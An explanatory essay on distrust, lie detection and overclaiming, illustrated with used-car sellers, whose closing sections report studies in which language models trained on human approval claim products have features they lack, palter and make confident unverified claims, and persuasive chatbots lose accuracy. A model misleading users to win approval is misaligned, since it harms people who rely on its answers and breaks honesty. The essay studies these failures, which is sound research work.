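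### What distrust costs

A buyer who ignores all sellers because some have fooled her can end up worse off. Suppose she would gain $300 by buying a car with a new gearbox and lose $400 by buying one with an old gearbox. If the chance of a new gearbox is 50%, she shouldn't buy. If every seller were careful and she bought whenever one said the gearbox was new, she would gain $132.50 per seller on average. In the mixed market, she gains about $78. The indifferent sellers therefore cost her about $55, and she would lose the other $78 if she stopped listening to everyone.

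Distrust can also drive honest sellers away, as the economist George Akerlof showed with his "market for lemons", or defective cars. Suppose a good car is worth $4,000 to a buyer and its owner won't sell for less than $3,000, while a lemon is worth $1,000 to a buyer and its owner will take anything above $500. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer the average value. If 20% of the cars are lemons, the offer is $3,400 and every car sells. If 40% are lemons, the offer is $2,800 and the owners of good cars keep them. Buyers then realise that only lemons are left and offer $1,000. For every hundred cars, 60 good ones go unsold through no fault of their owners, and buyers and sellers lose the $60,000 they could have shared.

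Inspections can rescue the market for roughly the cost of an inspection. In *Paranoia*, Oliver Habryka asks what happens when the man selling lemons also runs the inspection business, and another business that certifies inspectors. Habryka thinks nobody has a good general answer to opponents who anticipate how people check things and corrupt the checks. He says that in practice people respond in three ways, all of which can look mad from outside:

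- **They ignore sources.** Habryka stopped listening to the CDC, the American public health agency, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. He believes that it lied about how well masks worked in order to save them for workers who needed them. He assumes that it still had many good scientists, but he couldn't tell which they were.
- **They purge people they distrust.** The American loyalty investigations of the late 1940s and 1950s harmed many innocent people. There were real spies too, as decoded Soviet messages published in 1995 confirmed in the case of Julius Rosenberg.
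- **They become unpredictable.** Richard Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to think that he might do anything to end the war, including use nuclear weapons.

One of Habryka's readers objected that spies and nuclear threats have little to do with lemons, and that Nixon was making a threat, not coping with bad information. Habryka replied that the lemons model is only the simplest case of an adversary who controls what one sees, and agreed that it fits spies poorly. The same reader doubted that there are exactly three strategies. Habryka defended the number by describing a small agent whose opponent can predict it and feed it information. The agent can cut off the inputs that the opponent controls, hide its own workings, or make itself harder to predict. This list is reasonable, but it doesn't fully support the original three strategies, because hiding one's workings isn't the same as purging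 people.

Readers also disputed the story about the CDC. Some thought its early advice came from a mistaken belief about how the virus spread through the air, and one added that lying to save masks made little sense when people could sew cloth ones. If they are right, Habryka mistook an honest error for deception, a risk for anyone who has become suspicious.

Other readers thought Habryka had left out reputation, warranties and open courts, the most ordinary remedies. He accepted that reputation and open courts matter and said he hoped to write about them. These remedies would help the car buyer more than his three strategies because they let her tell careful sellers from indifferent ones. Provided the seller is still in business when she makes a claim, a warranty costs him $800 if the gearbox turns out to be old but little if it is new.

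Speakers can also exploit a listener's suspicion. A cult that persuades its members to distrust all outsiders becomes their only source of information. People who pride themselves on scepticism may likewise doubt one source but believe whatever its enemies tell them. A buyer who distrusts all dealers is no harder to fool if that distrust leads him to believe a stranger in the car park.

Moldoveanu and Baum (2026), in *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models*, look at the chains that most public claims depend on. A magazine recommends a dealer because a trade body certified him, the trade body relied on an inspector, and the inspector relied on the dealer's service books. Each normally vouches for what they pass on, which entitles the next to rely on it. A speaker can exploit these commitments by inventing a fact at the start of the chain, or by leaving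 a claim so vague that nobody can trace what it rests on. Moldoveanu and Baum argue that familiar ideas such as echo chambers and the spread of misinformation don't explain how speakers do this.

A dishonest source can mislead a listener even if everyone who passes on the claim is sincere. Suppose the magazine and the inspector both tell the buyer that the gearbox is new, and each report is three times as likely if the gearbox is new as if it isn't. If they checked separately, her odds rise from even to 9 to 1, or 90%. If both relied on the same page of the service book, she has only one report's worth of evidence and should be 75% sure. If the dealer writes that entry for every car, the reports give her no evidence and she should stay at 50%.

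Moldoveanu and Baum propose auditing such chains and repairing breaches of trust when they are discovered. As with the threat of a refund, an audit needn't catch every false claim if the penalty is large enough. But the dealer must not be able to choose or pay the auditor, who would otherwise be in the same position as the inspector who works for the man selling lemons.

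## How well listeners detect speech made without regard for truth

A buyer who can't audit a seller's records may try to judge him by his face and voice instead. Psychologists have tested for decades how well this works, nearly always with speakers who know they are lying. Listeners are bad at detecting these lies, and they should find it even harder to detect a speaker who has never considered whether his claim is true.

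### Judging a speaker's manner

In a typical experiment, some people lie, others tell the truth, and judges try to tell which is which. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combines the results of 206 reports, in which 24,483 people judged 4,435 speakers. The judges, who had no training or equipment and had never met the speakers, were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies.

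Judges labelled about 47% of lies and 39% of truths as lies, a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a seller is lying, and he then strikes her as a liar, she should raise her estimate only to 55%. That is little help to someone judging one seller. Bond and DePaulo object to the common view that people can hardly detect lies, because the effect is about average in size for social psychology, but they measured that effect across thousands of judgments.

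Experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, combined 108 studies and found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists did no better than other people. People who felt sure of their judgments were no more accurate than those who felt less sure.

Lies are hard to detect because liars and truth-tellers behave so much alike. Across 88 kinds of behaviour, the typical difference is a tenth of a standard deviation, which leaves the two groups overlapping by 96%. Mistaken beliefs about how liars behave seem to matter less. People all over the world say that liars avoid eye contact, which isn't true, but *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, a 2011 meta-analysis by Hartwig and Bond, suggests that they don't rely much on this belief in practice. It found that judgments of deception correlated only weakly with eye contact (−0.15)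 and much more strongly with seeming incompetent (0.59). The behaviour that made judges suspicious mostly matched the behaviour that went with lying.

Whether listeners believe a speaker can depend more on his usual manner than on his honesty. *Lie defectives*, in Science News, describes a later analysis in which Bond and DePaulo found that people believed credible-looking liars more often than truth-tellers who looked less credible. Speakers also look more deceptive when they badly want to be believed. A careful seller who needs the sale to pay his rent may therefore seem less honest than a relaxed one who never opened the service book.

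The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains much of this with his truth-default theory, which holds that people normally presume others are honest. In IAI's *When to believe lies*, he argues that life would be unworkable if people had to assess every statement they heard. This presumption also affects how accurate people seem in experiments. If someone believes every statement they hear, they will be right 90% of the time among people who tell the truth nine times in ten, but only 50% of the time in a laboratory where half the statements are lies.

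Suspicious listeners catch more lies but also disbelieve more honest statements, so suspicion doesn't make them better at telling the two apart. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine recalls an early experiment in which he and Steven McCornack warned people that a speaker might deceive them. The warning reduced their bias towards believing the speaker but didn't remove it. He also accepts that distrust makes people worse at recognising honest statements. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* reports large replications in which trusting people believed more of what they heard but were no better or worse at telling lies from truths.

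### A speaker with no lie to give away

To detect lies, psychologists look for signs such as fear, guilt and the strain of holding back the truth while telling a different story. A seller who vouches for a gearbox without checking it isn't holding back any truth about its condition. He may worry that the buyer will find out he never looked, but he would worry just as much if the gearbox were in good condition.

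*How private is private information?* studies a card game that makes this easier to see. A seller holds a red or a black card, and a buyer has to decide whether to buy the red product. The study measures her ability to detect deceit as

D = chance she buys red when his card is red − chance she buys red when it is black

D is 1 if she can always tell and 0 if she never can. Suppose the seller never looks at his card. Nothing in his face or voice can depend on its colour, so D will average 0 however observant she is. Likewise, nothing in the indifferent seller's face or voice can depend on the condition of the gearbox.

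An indifferent seller's manner might still reveal that he doesn't know what he is talking about. A perfect mind-reader would see that he had no opinion about the gearbox and would ignore him. But suppose the buyer is only as good at spotting indifferent sellers as people in experiments are at spotting liars. In the mixed market, where 30% of sellers were indifferent, the claim raised her confidence that the gearbox was new to 74%. She should raise that to 76% if the seller also seems honest, or lower it to 72% if he seems dishonest. She gains $300 from a car with a new gearbox and loses $400 on one with an old gearbox, so she should buy whenever she is more than 57% confident. She would therefore buy either way, and judging his manner doesn't improve her decision.

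### Asking for details

Listeners can learn more from what a speaker says than from how he looks. People who make up a story usually have fewer details to offer than people who remember an event, and liars have a reason to avoid details that somebody could check. The psychologists Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher based the verifiability approach on this reluctance. Investigators who use it look for details they could check. A card payment or a meeting with a named colleague would count, but a walk alone in the woods wouldn't.

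*The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports nine studies in which people judged statements by a single feature. In the first three, the statements came from students describing what they had done on campus in the previous 15 minutes. Half of the students had spent that time staging the theft of an exam and lied about it. Trained coders found an average of 8.3 checkable details in the true statements and 3.5 in the false ones.

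Participants who could judge the statements however they liked did no better than chance. Others rated only how detailed or how checkable each statement was, and they gave the true ones much higher ratings. Using the averages of these ratings, the researchers classified 65% to 70% of the statements correctly. One person's ratings would be less reliable than an average of many. In another study, however, four interviewers each made decisions on the spot, accepting any account they scored at least 6 out of 10 for detail. They were right about 91% of truthful people and 67% of liars.

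Two further studies compared people who judged only detail with people who considered four features, including detail. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated both comparisons with 549 new participants.

| Correct judgments | Detail only, no cut-off | Detail only, with a cut-off | Four features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verschuere and colleagues, eighth study | 58.9% | – | 54.3% |
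| Verschuere and colleagues, ninth study | – | 66.4% | 59.1% |
| Zickfeld and Elbæk | 62.4% | 67.0% | 64.2% |

In the replication, people who judged only detail did better than those who considered four features, but only when they had a cut-off score to apply, and then by less than three percentage points. Judging detail seems to help, though ignoring other features may add little.

When the speaker is indifferent to the truth, this method should work better than looking for nervousness. In one of the studies, liars described looking for a girl called Michelle at a bus stop they had never visited. Their accounts had few details because they had no memory to draw on. A seller who never opened the service book is in the same position.

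But Verschuere and colleagues point out that their truth-tellers were describing events they had lived through and could say a lot about. A careful seller who knows only that the book has an entry for a new gearbox in March may give fewer details than an indifferent seller, who can make up a description of the garage and the mechanic. The researchers also told people to lie, and they accept that liars with more at stake might add details to seem credible. *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* adds that counting details usually requires a transcript, which a border guard doesn't have time to make.

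Looking for detail can make a listener easier to fool. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, 43% of observers given no special instructions recognised that a deceptive interviewee was lying, compared with 23% of those told to look for detail. The difference may reflect how well that interviewee told a story, but a persuasive seller is likely to tell one well too.

The participants in the campus studies judged whether someone could check a detail, but did not check it themselves. Ringing the garage to check is a much stronger test, though a seller can prepare for this too. Suppose he makes five checkable statements, four copied from the service book and a false one about the gearbox. A buyer who checks one at random has only a 20% chance of catching him, and the four true statements may make her trust the false one. She would do better to check the statement that affects the price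 most.

### Asking how he knows and what would change his mind

When the buyer asks "How do you know?", the careful seller can fetch the service book. The indifferent seller must either admit he doesn't know or make up a source, which gives the buyer something else to check. If he says the last owner told him, she can ask for that owner's phone number.

Interviewers also use unexpected questions to make liars behave differently from truth-tellers. According to Verschuere and colleagues, a meta-analysis of this and related techniques found that people judged correctly 60% of the time, or 55% after correcting for publication bias. Unexpected questions are meant to disrupt a prepared story, so they may work even less well on a seller who improvises. A buyer learns more by checking the seller's answers than by watching how he behaves.

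She can also put the counterfactual test to the seller himself by asking what would change his mind. The careful seller might say, "If the garage has no record of the job, I'm wrong." The indifferent seller can easily say the same, but she then knows which evidence to look for. If a seller names evidence that nobody could obtain, or says that nothing would change his mind, she has less reason to rely on him. A mechanic who fitted the gearbox himself might also say that nothing would change his mind, so she should first ask the seller how he knows.

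A seller's reaction to a correction can also help show whether he cares if his claims are true. Suppose he says that a car's tyres are new, and the buyer shows him the date on the tyre wall, which proves that they are six years old. If 90% of careful sellers would admit the mistake, compared with 30% of indifferent ones, a seller who argues is seven times as likely to be indifferent as careful, assuming the buyer thought the two equally likely before. These percentages are illustrative, since psychologists have studied details much more than reactions to correction.

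Resisting a correction is a bad sign only if the correction is sound. Honest people rightly resist mistaken objections, and some struggle to admit any error. A seller who has convinced himself of his claims may argue longest. A seller who is indifferent to the truth but understands buyers might admit at once that the tyres aren't new, because this makes him seem trustworthy about the gearbox. A better test is what he tells the next customer. If he again says that the tyres are new, he withdrew the claim only to influence the first customer.

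### Claiming to know things that don't exist

Researchers call it overclaiming when people say they know something that doesn't exist. *Overclaiming. An international investigation using PISA data* (Jerrim, Parker and Shure, 2023) analysed answers from 40,550 pupils aged 15 in nine English-speaking countries, who took part in the 2012 round of PISA, an international survey of school achievement. The pupils rated how well they knew 16 mathematical terms, from "never heard of it" to "know it well, understand the concept". Three of the terms were invented: "proper number", "subjunctive scaling" and "declarative fraction".

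Boys overclaimed more than girls in all nine countries, usually by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Pupils from better-off families overclaimed more than those from poorer ones. Pupils in the United States and Canada overclaimed most, and those in Ireland, Northern Ireland and Scotland least. The quarter of pupils who overclaimed most were also more confident about real tasks. About two thirds of them thought they could work out a car's petrol consumption, compared with 40% of the quarter who overclaimed least. Most of this confidence gap remained when the researchers compared pupils of similar measured ability at the same school.

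Some of these pupils may have ticked boxes carelessly, but overclaiming barely correlated with the effort they said they put into the test. A more serious problem is that "proper number" looks like a real term. An earlier version of the study, *Bullshitters. Who Are They and What Do We Know about Their Lives?* (2019), suggests that some pupils confused it with "real number". Stronger pupils were especially likely to say they knew it. In Ireland, the best quarter at mathematics seemed to overclaim by 0.87 standard deviations more than the weakest quarter, but the gap fell to 0.11 when the researchers allowed for pupils of different ability responding differently to this term. The earlier version also put the difference between boys and girls at 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations in most countries, so the size of that difference depends a good deal on how one combines the three answers.

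In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning investigated whether overclaimers know that they are exaggerating. People who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed to know more invented financial terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. In another study, the researchers warned some participants that a list contained made-up terms. Even then, self-proclaimed experts were more likely to say they knew terms such as "meta-toxins", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*. Making people feel more expert in geography also led them to claim to know more places that didn't exist.

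These results suggest that many overclaimers are sincere. They seem to reason that because a term sounds familiar and they know the subject, they must have come across it. Other people overclaim because they have something to gain. Jerrim and colleagues cite work by Patrick Dunlop and others in which overclaiming was greatest when the questions were relevant to a job people were applying for.

A question about the "Harlan valve" would therefore catch the self-persuaded seller as well as the indifferent one. The buyer should discount both, so she doesn't need to tell them apart. But she should ask about several parts, because a careful seller could mistake one invented name for a real one. If a seller claims to know eight out of ten real parts and six out of ten invented ones, his claim to know a part is hardly evidence that it exists. The test also works best on people who don't expect it.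 *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024) found that real expertise offers some protection against overclaiming, so a seller who knows gearboxes well may pass the test and still have no idea what is in this car.

### When people talk without evidence

A listener may also be able to predict when a speaker will say something without evidence. *The results are in from the first study* (Jarrett, 2018) describes two experiments on this by the psychologist John Petrocelli. In the first, 594 people read online that a man called Jim had withdrawn from a city council election, and Petrocelli asked them to suggest five reasons. He gave half of them 13 facts about Jim beforehand. He also told half that they didn't have to give any reasons, and half that people who knew Jim extremely well would score their answers. Participants then rated how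 much they had cared about evidence and established knowledge.

People admitted to more bullshitting if they knew nothing about Jim, felt obliged to answer, or expected an audience that didn't know him. Feeling obliged to answer mattered more than what the audience knew. People who felt obliged to answer but knew nothing about Jim bullshitted a lot even when they knew their judges were better informed.

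In the second experiment, people explained their views on nuclear weapons, capital punishment and affirmative action. Some of them expected a sociology professor who was an expert on these issues to read their answers. Those who thought the professor disagreed with them admitted to the least bullshitting, while those who thought he agreed admitted to about as much as people who hadn't been told about a professor. An expert listener may do little to deter bullshitting if the speaker expects agreement.

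The main weakness of both experiments is that participants rated themselves. Jarrett notes that independent ratings would have helped. Another problem is that Petrocelli asked for possible reasons in the first experiment. Somebody who knows nothing about Jim and suggests that he was ill is guessing honestly, but can hardly claim to have relied on evidence. The results show more clearly when people talk without evidence than when they try to pass off guesses as knowledge.

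Still, they suggest some useful habits. A buyer who says "You must know whether the gearbox is new" makes it awkward for the seller to admit that he doesn't. She would do better to say that it's fine if he doesn't know, and to ask before revealing which answer she hopes for. Petrocelli warns that threatening to challenge people could end the conversation without making anybody more careful about evidence.

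### Who falls for nonsense

Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2015), in *On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit*, tested how people judge sentences from websites that combine fashionable words at random, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty." In their first study, 280 students rated the profundity of ten such sentences from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat profound" and "fairly profound". Students who did worse on reasoning and vocabulary tests gave higher ratings, as did those who believed in the paranormal. Later studies in Slovakia and Romania also linked higher ratings to unfounded beliefs.

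Craig Dalton objected in 2016 that readers may find real insight in a random sentence, as people do when they meditate on a riddle. Pennycook and colleagues replied that the sentence is still bullshit because nobody composed it with concern for truth. They are right about the sentence, but Dalton's point makes it harder to say that a reader who rates it highly is mistaken. Students may also have assumed that a researcher wouldn't ask them about a meaningless sentence.

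Random nonsense is also a poor substitute for speech chosen for its effect. The website doesn't tailor its sentences to a listener or benefit if anyone believes them. Someone who laughs at those sentences might still immediately believe a plain claim about a gearbox. False news stories are a closer match, because the people who write them usually want to be believed. Jerrim and colleagues cite a study by Pennycook and David Rand in which people who overclaimed also rated false news as more accurate.

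Littrell, Risko and Fugelsang (2021) found that people who more often bullshit to impress or persuade others are also more receptive to misleading claims, contrary to the saying that you can't bullshit a bullshitter. In three studies, 826 participants reported how often they bullshitted and then responded to profound-sounding nonsense, scientific-sounding nonsense and false news. The link held for all three types of material after the researchers allowed for differences in intelligence and thinking style, but they did not find the same link for bullshitting to avoid awkward questions. Persuading people and detecting bullshit are evidently different skills, since a person can learn which sentences persuade people without learning to check them. However, people who openly admit to bullshitting may not be typical of those who do it, and skilled bullshitters may have reasons to keep quiet.

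Littrell and Fugelsang later found that the people who were worst at spotting bullshit greatly overestimated how well they had done and thought they were better than average, while the best underestimated how well they had done. Some of this pattern would appear in any such study, because people with the lowest scores have little room to underestimate them. Even so, a buyer's confidence that she can see through salesmen is little evidence that she can.

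### Are listeners more vigilant than this suggests?

Sperber, Mercier and their colleagues argue that people are much harder to fool than these experiments suggest. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), they reason that if listeners were easy to mislead, speakers would exploit them, and listeners would do better to ignore everyone. People still listen to each other, so they must have ways of filtering what they hear. Listeners consider whether the speaker is competent and well disposed towards them, and whether the claim fits what they already know. Even four-year-olds prefer to learn new words from somebody who has named familiar objects correctly.

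Mercier develops the case in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that most attempts at mass persuasion fail. On this view, lie-detection experiments remove most of what listeners normally use. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges already knew the speakers or had special help. A real buyer knows that the seller wants her money, and she can ask questions, compare his story with other people's and come back next week.

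The philosopher Kourken Michaelian doubts that this explains why people go on listening. They might keep listening because most speakers are honest most of the time, even if listeners are bad at detecting dishonesty. Levine's theory gives a similar explanation. The two sides agree more than they seem to about what listeners should do, since Levine also thinks that people become suspicious when they notice a motive to deceive. The psychologist Chris Street thinks that people adapt by using whatever information they have, including general knowledge about the situation when a speaker's behaviour tells them little. Levine and Street conclude in *Lie–truth judgments* that their theories describe different mental processes but often predict the same behaviour.

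People may not use such general knowledge enough, though. In *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues*, Zheng, Rozenkrantz and Sharot (2024) link poor lie detection to relying too little on statistical cues and too much on one's own behaviour as a guide. An honest buyer who judges sellers by what she would say in their place is likely to trust dishonest ones.

Vigilance is particularly weak against speech optimised to be believed, because the speaker has already allowed for the listener's checks when choosing what to say. Suppose that 5% of old cars have new engines and 50% have new gearboxes, and that a seller chooses his claims partly by how likely buyers are to believe them. If buyers doubt him when he says a car has a new engine, he will say it has a new gearbox instead, whether or not it is true. Their scepticism makes his claims true ten times as often, which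 helps buyers who take him at his word. But a buyer who already knew that half of old cars had new gearboxes learns nothing from his claim about this one.

Vigilant listeners can influence what a speaker says. Petrocelli's participants took more care when they expected an expert to disagree with them, even though nobody had yet caught them out. Sperber and Mercier's argument is therefore most convincing where listeners can check claims and speakers know it, and least convincing when a stranger makes a plausible claim that nobody will check.

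### What a listener can do cheaply

One good check helps the buyer more than an hour of watching the seller's face. After hearing his claim in the mixed market, she is 74% sure that the gearbox is new. If she buys on his word, she has a 26% chance of losing $400, an average loss of about $103. A phone call to the garage that settled the matter would save her that much on average. She should make the call if it takes five minutes, but she shouldn't pay an investigator $200.

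A buyer can't phone someone to check every statement, so she should start with the ones that would change her decision. She can easily ask the seller how he knows, and do so before showing what she hopes to hear. If he gives a source, she can contact it herself, using a number she has looked up instead of one he gives her. If he says he doesn't know, she should thank him and not hold it against him, because a seller who loses sales by admitting ignorance will soon stop admitting it.

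A skilled speaker will adapt to the ways listeners judge honesty. A used-car seller, for example, will give more detail to buyers who look for it. If they ask for sources, he will name a previous owner who has moved abroad, and if they test how he takes corrections, he will have a small mistake ready to admit. He can also learn to recognise buyers who check, tell them only what is in the service book, and make things up for everyone else. A buyer who gets an honest answer because she seems likely to ring the garage shouldn't assume that a less careful buyer would get one too.

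Some adaptations take him more effort than others. He can easily sound detailed or gracious without knowing anything about the car, but to give an answer that the garage won't contradict if someone calls, he usually has to look in the service book first.

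## Language models trained to win approval

A car seller learns from his customers' reactions which claims persuade people. Companies that make chatbots collect such reactions deliberately. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The model first learns to do this from books and websites. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. A second program learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from that program.

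Training a language model to win approval resembles the selection rule, with predicted approval in place of the seller's expected profit. Suppose a dealer's chatbot has no information about a car's gearbox. Raters give "I have no record of that" 5 points out of 10, and "It was replaced last year" 8 points, or 0 if they discover it is false. If half of these claims are false, raters would have to catch more than three quarters of the false ones before the honest answer scored higher on average. The threat of a refund likewise favours true claims only if somebody checks often enough.

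Training a model to win approval only partly resembles optimising speech to be believed. People also approve of jokes and apologies, which they don't take as information. When raters can easily check an answer, their approval favours accuracy, and developers also train models on tasks where a program checks the answers. Training can select for answers that raters believe without the model calculating what they will believe, much as the toothpaste company kept whichever slogan sold best.

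In the 2024 paper *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater objected to calling chatbots' errors "hallucinations". As Wyatt explains in *Output first*, they distinguish "soft" bullshit, which is indifferent to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also aims to mislead people about the speaker's agenda. They thought ChatGPT produced at least the soft kind. The same year, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback could make a model's wrong answers more convincing without making the model better at the task. Neither paper measured how far a model's claims depend on its own estimate of what is true.

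### The Bullshit Index

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, proposed such a measure. For each statement they record the probability that the model gives to its being true, which they call its belief, and whether the model affirms or denies it. They then calculate the correlation between the two, a number from −1 to 1, and ignore its sign:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

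The correlation is √(q(1 − q)) × (a − d) / s, where q is the share of statements the model affirms, a is the average belief in those statements, d is the average belief in the statements it denies, and s is the standard deviation of all the beliefs.

Suppose four speakers each think that cars A and B are 90% likely to have new gearboxes and that cars C and D are 10% likely to.

| Speaker | A | B | C | D | Correlation | Index |
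|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | new | new | old | old | 1 | 0 |
| Consistent liar | old | old | new | new | −1 | 0 |
| Ignores beliefs | new | old | new | old | 0 | 1 |
| Lies about one car | new | new | new | old | 0.58 | 0.42 |

For the honest speaker, the average beliefs are 0.9 and 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the correlation is (0.8/0.4) × 0.5 = 1. The liar's claims depend on his beliefs just as closely, but in reverse, so both speakers score zero. A buyer who knew the liar was lying could learn as much from him as from the honest speaker, but she could learn nothing from the speaker who ignores his beliefs.

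The indifferent seller, who says that every gearbox is new, has no score on the index, because a correlation is undefined when the claims never vary. A low score above zero doesn't prove indifference, because an honest speaker can get one if his beliefs are less certain. If he thought the four cars had a 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% chance of having a new gearbox, and called a gearbox new whenever the chance was above 50%, he would score 0.14. The index also compares claims with beliefs instead of facts, so a sincere speaker with false beliefs scores low. Liang and colleagues designed it this way to separate honest mistakes from disregard for the truth.

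### Before and after training on ratings

Liang and colleagues' main experiment used imaginary shopping conversations. A shopper sees the prices of three products and asks a chatbot which of them has some feature, such as a particular kind of television screen. In different versions, the researchers privately told the chatbot that the cheapest product had the feature, that it lacked the feature, or neither. This gave them 3,600 scenarios. They tested two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after training them for immediate user satisfaction.

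For Llama-3-8b, these are the percentages of answers claiming that the product had the feature:

| Private information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Suppose a shopper thinks the product is equally likely to have or lack the feature, and the chatbot has the relevant information. Before training, a "yes" was 7.4 times as likely if the product had the feature as if it lacked it, so hearing one should raise her confidence from 50% to 88%. After training, a "yes" was only 1.4 times as likely, so her confidence should rise to just 59%. A "no" remained strong evidence that the product lacked the feature, being about 17 times as likely for products without it as for products with it before training, and about 21 times as likely afterwards. But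 the trained model answered "no" for only a quarter of the products that lacked the feature, compared with 62% before training.

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, and for the most part had not become confused about it. The model still said "yes" more often when "yes" was the true answer, so it had not become wholly indifferent to the truth.

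They also looked for four kinds of misleading language. The table shows how much each increased after training, in the shopping conversations and in two other sets of questions. One, BullshitEval, has 2,400 scenarios in which a model plays one of 100 assistants, such as a financial adviser. The other covers political subjects.

| Type | What it means | Shopping | BullshitEval | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
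| Empty rhetoric | Attractive language with no substance | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm claim | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Paltering | Literally true statements that mislead | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Unverified claims | Confident claims without evidence | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

Training raised satisfaction as intended, with more than 80% of answers in the shopping test now receiving the top rating, an increase of 48%. But paltering became more harmful. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each type of language reduced the value people got from their decisions, holding the other types constant. Paltering lowered it by 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards, while the figure for unverified claims barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.53. Empty rhetoric made no clear difference, which suggests that shoppers were better at ignoring praise than at noticing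 what a true answer left out.

These figures depend on another language model, which labelled the answers. It agreed with the majority of human judges 70% to 90% of the time, but the judges hardly agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. One BullshitEval scenario shows why answers are hard to label. In it, a model has to sell a red car that has had minor accidents and whose engine misfires. GPT-4o-mini called the car "definitely eye-catching" and mentioned the misfires, but added that they might be easy to fix. Readers could disagree about whether this is misleading or ordinary salesmanship that discloses the fault.

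Asking models to write out their reasoning before answering didn't reliably help. It increased empty rhetoric and paltering, by 20.9% and 11.5% respectively for GPT-4o-mini. Telling a model to serve both a customer and a company with conflicting interests increased all four types. On political questions, models used weasel words more than any other type.

The index is harder to interpret in a further test, where GPT-4o scored 0.987 and GPT-4o-mini 0.952. Liang and colleagues used only scenarios in which the product had a known fault. A model that understood them all would hold much the same belief each time, leaving little variation for its claims to correlate with. A score near one might therefore reflect the choice of scenarios. The paper also lists correlations of −0.13 and −0.48 for these models, which don't match the scores, although −0.013 and −0.048 would.

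The shopping experiment provides better evidence because the researchers controlled the facts and compared the same models before and after training. But those models were small, and their training rewarded immediate satisfaction, whereas commercial developers combine several kinds of training. The experiment shows what this incentive can do, but it can't establish how often current chatbots mislead people.

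The project page for *Machine Bullshit* (2025) suggests a remedy from the team's earlier work: simulate what happens after the conversation, and only then ask for a rating. A shopper who has discovered that her new television lacks the screen she wanted will give the chatbot a lower rating for saying it had one.

### Does a model have beliefs to ignore?

Liang and colleagues measure a model's belief by asking it a multiple-choice question and recording the probability it gives to the first token of its answer. This probability describes what the model is likely to write next, which isn't obviously the same as what it takes to be true. They defend the word "belief" by speaking of "effective belief", meaning how the model represents reality internally, and "effective intent", meaning the outcomes it prioritises.

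A person's belief affects more than his answer to one question. The seller who has persuaded himself that his car is reliable would drive it across the Alps. To show that a model has something comparable, researchers could check whether its estimate stays about the same when they reword the question, and whether the estimate also guides other choices, such as which product the model orders for a shopper who needs the feature. Training on ratings might also change how a model answers the multiple-choice questions used to measure its belief. The measured belief would then shift along with the model's claims, and the index could miss the change it was meant to detect.

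The shopping results don't depend on whether the word "belief" applies to a model, because the researchers wrote the facts into the model's private information and could compare its answers with them directly. On a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, the link between the answers and the facts fell from 0.575 to 0.269 after training. The question of belief matters more when a model answers from memory, because telling an honest mistake from a claim made regardless of the truth then requires some measure of the model's own estimate of what is true.

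*Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which three models answered multiple-choice questions with instructions to tell the truth, lie or bullshit. When instructed to tell the truth, the models chose the correct answer at least 99.9% of the time, but their responses to the instruction to bullshit differed markedly from one another. They generally wrote less reasoning when telling the truth than when lying or bullshitting.

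So these models could pick out the right answers. But a model instructed to bullshit may be working out how a bullshitter would answer, which could take more reasoning than telling the truth. A seller who is indifferent to the truth, by contrast, doesn't bother to check the service book.

### Models told to persuade

Someone can also ask a model to persuade people. That person then decides what listeners should believe, and the model writes the sentences.

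*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured how much chatbots changed people's political views and how accurate their claims were. The claims averaged 77 out of 100 for accuracy, and 81% scored above 50. But whatever made a chatbot more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. The most persuasive instruction, which asked for plenty of information, led chatbots to make more factual claims per conversation but lowered their accuracy. Accuracy fell especially far in the most persuasive models, GPT-4.5 and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o. Training models to persuade also tended to make them less accurate where it made them more persuasive.

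This may be because a chatbot pushed to produce more facts runs out of well-established ones, rather than because false claims are more persuasive than true ones. Larger models were also more accurate than smaller ones when both had the same training for conversation, so persuasiveness and accuracy didn't always conflict.

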